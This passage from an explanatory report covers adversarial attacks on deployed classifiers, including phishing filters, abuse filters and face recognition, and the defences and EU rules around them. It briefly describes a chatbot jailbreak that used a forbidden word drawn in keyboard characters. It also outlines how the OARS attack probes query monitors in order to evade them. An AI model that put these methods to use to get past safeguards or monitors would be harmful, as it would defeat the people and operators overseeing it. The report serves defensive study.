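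### Which attacks leave a record

Operators can count the attacks they block, and people report some of those that get through. An attack that fools both the filter and its human targets may leave no record. Failed and clumsy attempts are therefore the easiest to study, which makes attackers look less skilled than they are.

| Source | Attacks it includes | Attacks it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A phishing detector's review queue | Pages with middling scores | Pages that the detector rated harmless |
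| Phishing emails that employees report | Emails that passed the filters but made someone suspicious | Emails that nobody noticed |
| Yuan and colleagues' images | Images that were still online and that their program recognised | Images that moderators had removed or that also fooled the program |
| Incident databases | Attacks that someone discovered and made public | Attacks that victims missed or kept private |

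Boulila, Dacier and colleagues (2025), in *A closer look at modern evasive phishing emails*, studied emails that employees at five companies reported over ten months. Every email had passed all the companies' automatic defences. This avoids the main problem with a review queue, but the study could include only emails that a recipient had recognised as phishing.

Draganovic and colleagues showed 126 people real phishing pages that had got past a commercial detector, without telling them the study was about phishing. Most people easily recognised some of the pages, but the best ones fooled nearly everyone, including IT experts.

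### Incident databases and surveys

In August 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, which then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. The keyword "evasion" returned two results, and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. They found no evidence that adversarial examples had caused any real incident in the database. However, a keyword search can miss reports that use other words. For example, a journalist describing a blurred logo would be unlikely to use either term.

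*When Your AI Becomes a Target*, published in 2024, combined earlier reports with newly collected ones but found only 32 AI security incidents. Many happened because organisations had not followed established security or privacy practices. Public accounts often lacked important details about the company and its AI system, so it was hard to tell what the attackers wanted. A collection this small can show that certain kinds of incident occur, but not how common they are.

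Surveys show what practitioners worry about rather than what attackers do. Apruzzese and colleagues summarise several from 2020 to 2022. In a 2020 survey of 28 companies, most participants did not know how to respond to attacks on machine learning, and their main worry was data poisoning. In 2022, researchers asked hundreds of practitioners about defending against such attacks, and the general response was "Why do so?"

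The summary doesn't explain how the surveys recruited respondents, so it is unclear whether the answers represent the industry. The surveys also predate today's AI agents. A company that isn't looking for adversarial examples is unlikely to detect many, so low concern and few known incidents may partly reinforce each other.

### Glasses and other disguises

The 2022 database search found no cases of adversarial examples, including printed glasses and patterned clothing, but this is weak evidence that people don't use them. Someone who avoids recognition by a surveillance camera has no reason to report it, and the camera's operator may never find out. RealAI's test on phones was a company demonstration. Sales of patterned clothing show that people want to avoid recognition, but not whether the clothing works.

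Criminals can also fool face recognition without adversarial examples. An ordinary mask hides the features that the system needs. A realistic mask of the victim, a replayed video or a face-swapping program presents the victim's likeness, so the system may match the face correctly but fail to detect that the victim isn't there. Adversarial glasses instead make the classifier misidentify the wearer's own face. A report that a criminal fooled face recognition is therefore evidence of adversarial glasses only if it establishes which method the criminal used.

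## Why deployed systems are hard to protect

A deployed classifier has to be open to ordinary users, answer quickly, make few mistakes on harmless inputs and often run for months without an update. Attackers can exploit all of these requirements. But the operator can also use defenses that laboratory tests usually leave out, such as banning an account or asking a person to review a comment.

### Choosing which changes to resist

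A designer has to decide in advance which changes a classifier should withstand. Adversarial training needs a limit on the size of the changes, and a spelling corrector needs a list of words. An attacker can then choose a kind of change the designer didn't plan for. For this reason, networks trained to resist faint changes across a whole picture did badly against printed eyeglass frames.

Vassilev and colleagues give an extreme example in which a chatbot refused a request containing a forbidden word, but gave the harmful answer when the user drew the word with keyboard characters. The two requests mean the same thing, but they differ by more edits than any reasonable limit would allow.

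An operator might hope to avoid the problem by rejecting any input that looks altered, without working out what it originally showed. Vassilev and colleagues cite a proof by Tramèr that this is as hard as classifying altered inputs correctly. Suppose a detector accepts every original picture and rejects every picture that an attacker has changed by up to ε and that the classifier gets wrong. A program could then classify a picture altered by up to ε/2 as follows:

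1. Search all the pictures within ε/2 of the altered one until the detector accepts one. The search can't fail, because the original is among them.
2. Use the classifier's answer for the accepted picture. This picture is within ε of the original, so the detector would have rejected it if the answer were wrong.

The search could take far too long to be practical. But a claim to have a near-perfect detector implies that near-perfect robust classification is possible against perturbations half as large, so it deserves as much suspicion as a claim to have built such a classifier.

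### Repeated attempts and shared tricks

Suppose a filter catches 99% of the disguised versions of an insult, and an abuser tries versions at random. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. With 300 attempts, it is 95%. An abuser who can see the filter's scores needs fewer attempts.

Even a strict limit on attempts may not be enough. If a door allows five attempts, an impersonation that works one time in six, like the two weakest in the 2016 eyeglass trial, would have a 60% chance of opening it (1 − (5/6)⁵), assuming the attempts were independent. Attempts by the same person in the same light probably aren't independent, so the true chance could be much lower.

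Attackers can also reuse a successful attack, and once someone publishes it, others don't have to search for their own. Vassilev and colleagues describe universal perturbations, each a small change that makes a classifier misjudge most pictures it is added to. The same perturbation often works on networks of other designs too. Researchers also found a universal way to evade a malware detector from the security company Cylance.

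### Slow updates and shared components

An operator can block a known misspelling in minutes, but fixing the model takes longer. Someone has to collect and label examples, retrain the model, check that it still handles ordinary inputs, and distribute the new version. Jigsaw's more misspelling-resistant model, for example, came into use in 2021 but did not replace the English model at that time.

To save memory and computation on phones and cameras, developers often store a model's parameters as 8-bit whole numbers instead of 32-bit decimals. Vassilev and colleagues report that the lower precision amplifies errors and makes the model easier to attack. Robust accuracy measured on the full model may therefore overstate the robustness of the copy on a phone.

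Many companies build on the same public models, which an attacker can download and study without querying the company's system. Keeping a model private may not be enough to protect it. Researchers got past the email protection of the security company Proofpoint by training a model to imitate it and using what they learned from the copy.

Combining classifiers is also less useful when they have similar weaknesses. Each of the four image detectors in Yuan and colleagues' study of disguised advertisements missed between 60.3% and 71.5% of the images. If their mistakes had been independent, at most 0.715⁴, or 26%, of the images would have got past all four, but 35.6% did, probably because the heaviest disguises were hard for every detector.

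### What a stricter filter costs

Most people who use a comment section aren't attacking it, so even a small rise in false positives affects many of them. Suppose a site receives a million comments a day. If 1% are abusive and 5% of those are disguised, there are 500 disguised comments and 990,000 harmless ones. A stricter filter that wrongly flags another 0.5% of the harmless comments would add 4,950 errors a day and catch at most 500 disguised comments.

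The balance depends on how common evasion is:

| Share of abuse that is disguised | Disguised comments | Added errors | Errors per catch if the filter catches all of them | Errors per catch if it catches 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 4,950 | 9.9 | 16.5 |
| 20% | 2,000 | 4,950 | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| 50% | 5,000 | 4,950 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 8,000 | 4,950 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

In general, the number of errors per catch is

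f × (1 − a) / (a × d × r),

where a is the share of comments that are abusive, d is the share of abuse that is disguised, r is the share of disguised abuse that the stricter filter newly catches, and f is the rise in the false positive rate. The stricter filter is worthwhile if missing one abusive comment does more harm than that number of false positives.

That comparison depends on what happens to a flagged comment. If the site only holds it back for an hour, ten delays may be acceptable to stop one threat. The harm is much greater if the site deletes the comment or counts it towards a ban.

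The figures also change during a harassment campaign. If 10% of comments are abusive and half of those are disguised, the same filter makes 4,500 errors and can catch up to 50,000 comments. A site could therefore switch on the stricter filter only during an attack. If the filter runs all the time, it keeps making errors every day, but many of its catches may stop once abusers change their spellings.

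### Who bears the errors

False positives affect some users more than others. A filter trained to treat unusual spellings as suspicious may misclassify dialect, slang or an unfamiliar name as an attempt at evasion. Suppose 5% of the harmless comments in the example are in a dialect, and the stricter filter wrongly flags 5% of those. That makes 2,475 errors, half of the total, and the other half is spread over the remaining 940,500 comments. The average error rate is still 0.5%, but a harmless comment in the dialect is 19 times as likely to be flagged as any other harmless comment.

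Making a text-moderation filter suspicious of non-standard spelling could worsen an existing bias. Sap and colleagues reported in 2019 that classifiers trained on widely used datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive if they were in African American English.

Defences against disguised text can also harm people who write in non-Latin scripts. A rule against look-alike characters can flag someone who has an ordinary reason to mix Cyrillic and Latin letters in a sentence, and text normalisation can corrupt correctly written words. Most experiments on disguised text have used English, so there is little evidence of how much harm these errors do in other languages.

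Vassilev and colleagues report that optimising a model for robustness can make it less accurate and less fair. They recommend measuring all three together for every new defence, because a designer who reports only robustness may hide losses in accuracy or fairness.

### Limiting and monitoring queries

Operators can slow the search for an adversarial example by limiting queries, charging for them, or returning a category instead of a score. At 100 queries a day, an attack that needs 1,000 would take one account ten days. Ten accounts could finish it in a day, so the limit works only if it is hard to open new accounts. It also does little against attacks that need few queries, like the eyeglass team's attacks on Face++, which averaged between 25 and 134 queries. And a website can't easily hide whether a comment has appeared, so an abuser can see whether each attempt worked.

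Defenders can also try to detect the search for an adversarial image, because an attacker usually sends many nearly identical pictures while searching. The monitoring system in *Blacklight* (2020) gives each picture a compact fingerprint, which small changes leave largely intact, and looks for close matches among earlier queries. If it compares queries from all accounts, spreading the search over many accounts doesn't help the attacker.

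In its designers' tests, *Blacklight* often detected an attack after a handful of queries, long before the several thousand the attack needed to succeed. The designers also simulated attackers who knew the exact gradient at every query, and the system detected all the attacks modelled on Carlini and Wagner's method and 81% of those modelled on PGD.

In 2023, Feng and colleagues developed a stronger adaptive attack called OARS. The attacker first sends test queries to learn how similar two pictures can be before the monitor rejects one, then keeps later queries just different enough to pass while still moving towards an adversarial example. Adding OARS to standard attacks raised their success rate against recent monitors of this kind from almost 0% to almost 100% on several image collections. An operator could hide rejections by flagging queries silently, but the attacker would then still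 get answers to them.

This kind of monitoring is harder to use for comments, because honest people also submit similar versions of the same text, especially if they see a toxicity score as they type. Someone making a comment more polite can produce much the same series of queries as someone disguising an insult.

Monitoring a system's queries cannot reveal an attack while someone prepares it on another model. If the attacker then sends only the finished example, the monitor has no earlier queries to compare it with.

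### Account penalties and human review

Banning accounts discourages evasion only if accounts are hard to replace. In the largest advertising campaign that Yuan and colleagues found, the accounts posted about one image each, so banning an account after its first advertisement would hardly have reduced the number of advertisements. Penalties work better against someone who wants to keep an established account with friends or followers. They also make false positives more serious, because a harmless user can lose an account.

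A person can still judge an adversarial example correctly, so human review could help, but only if the example reaches a reviewer. A well-disguised comment or phishing page can bypass the review queue.

Checking accepted comments at random catches few of those disguised to get past the filter. If 500 in a million were disguised, a reviewer who read 1,000 a day would find one about every two days. User reports are a much better guide, but by the time one arrives, the victim has usually read the abuse.

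False positives also take up reviewers' time. The stricter filter in the example would send reviewers up to 5,450 more comments a day. At the New York Times's 2017 rate of about 860 comments per moderator per day, these would occupy six or seven people, and more than 90% of what they read would be harmless.

### Liveness and depth checks

Face recognition systems can check whether a real person is in front of the camera. ISO/IEC 30107, an international standard, covers presentation attacks, in which someone presents something to a biometric sensor to interfere with the system. The attacker may want to pass as another person or to avoid recognition. The standard doesn't cover attacks that bypass the camera and feed an altered file to the software.

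Part 3 of the standard explains how to test a system's defences. The tester tries several kinds of attack, such as printed photographs, replayed videos and masks, and reports how often the system accepts each kind as genuine. The tester also reports how often the system rejects genuine users. Good results against masks are not evidence that the system resists patterned glasses, which have to be tested separately.

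Wearing patterned glasses to fool the system counts as an attack under the standard. But a liveness check would probably not stop the wearer, because it tests for signs of a living person, such as blinking, natural movement or a face with real depth, and the wearer has all of these.

Depth measurements are more useful when the system also uses them to identify the person, which is probably why the iPhone resisted RealAI's printed glasses. But adding a depth sensor doesn't guarantee this benefit. Vassilev and colleagues warn that an attack on one kind of data can mislead a model that combines several. Requiring the colour image and the face shape to match separately should be safer, because the attacker has to fool both checks.

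Liveness checks still address a common form of fraud. ID.me, which verified identities for US state unemployment agencies, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. According to Vassilev and colleagues, people wore masks, used deepfakes, or showed pictures and videos of someone else. In a later case, US prosecutors said a New Jersey man wore various wigs to get fake driver's licences verified, as part of a $2.5 million fraud. A liveness check would not have stopped him, because he was a real person in front of the camera.

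These measures also need some cooperation from the person. Staff at a border gate can ask travellers to take off their glasses, and a phone can prompt its user to turn their head, but a surveillance camera on a street can't do either.

### What official guidance and the law require

Vassilev and colleagues identify adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification as the defences that have held up best, but say that building a model that is both accurate and resistant to these attacks is still an open problem. Their taxonomy is voluntary guidance and doesn't set an acceptable level of risk. Organisations have to decide which properties matter most for each use, and those that rely on models where mistakes are serious may need protection beyond testing.

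Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Their security measures must address adversarial examples "where appropriate". The article doesn't specify a perturbation budget, a test attack or a minimum robust accuracy. Companies must declare a system's accuracy in its instructions, but the article doesn't explicitly require them to state its accuracy under attack.

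*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) distinguishes failures caused by an attacker from those with ordinary causes, such as inputs that differ from the training data. Article 15 of the Act covers errors and faults in one paragraph and attacks in another. A company can't satisfy the paragraph on attacks just by showing that its system works despite bad lighting or careless typing.

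Article 15 does not cover many of the systems that researchers have attacked. The high-risk list, which Statewatch's *Annex I* reproduces, includes remote biometric identification but excludes systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be. According to the European Commission's *Biometrics* page, identifying a burglary suspect from a security camera is high-risk, but unlocking a phone, logging in to a bank or controlling access to an office is not. Article 15 will therefore apply to many cameras that people might try to dodge, but not to most phones and doors that they might try to open by impersonating someone.

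The EU AI Act's high-risk list has no separate entry for abuse filters, and the European Commission says that a content moderation tool doesn't count as biometric categorisation. The Act leaves requirements for cars to separate vehicle laws.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) also delayed the duties. They apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the high-risk list, which includes remote face identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. The reasons given in the regulation are late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

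Systems on the market before these dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A company can keep selling new units of an older model if the design stays the same. This could discourage redesigns that make a system harder to fool, since a significant change ends the exemption.

Under European Union law, a high-risk system that meets certain conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act, a separate law on the security of digital products, counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act. How much this protects against adversarial examples will depend on how companies and regulators apply those conditions.

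### Can layers of protection make attacks uneconomic?

Some security specialists argue that an operator doesn't need a robust classifier, because several imperfect measures can together make attacks unprofitable. Vassilev and colleagues similarly argue that testing before release can prevent enough easy attacks that the rest take more effort or skill than most attackers can manage, though it can't guarantee safety.

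Suppose an advertiser pays $0.50 for each account and uses it to post one disguised advertisement, which always gets past the filter. The advertisement earns $0.10 for every hour it stays online. If it stays up for ten hours, it earns $1.00, and the advertiser makes a profit of $0.50. If user reports get it removed after two hours, it earns $0.20, and the advertiser loses $0.30. Faster removal makes the attack unprofitable even though the filter never catches the advertisement.

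This argument is plausible for spam and illicit advertising, where attackers need volume and the operator can learn from what gets through. It is much weaker when one success is enough. An intruder needs to open a door only once, and a threat can frighten its target even if a moderator soon deletes it. People who post abuse may not care about profit. Someone who avoids recognition by a street camera may leave nothing for the operator to notice, in which case none of the later measures apply.

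If the main difficulty in an attack is finding a disguise that gets through, AI agents could soon do much of that work. They would help less where the attacker needs a new phone number or a verified identity for every account.
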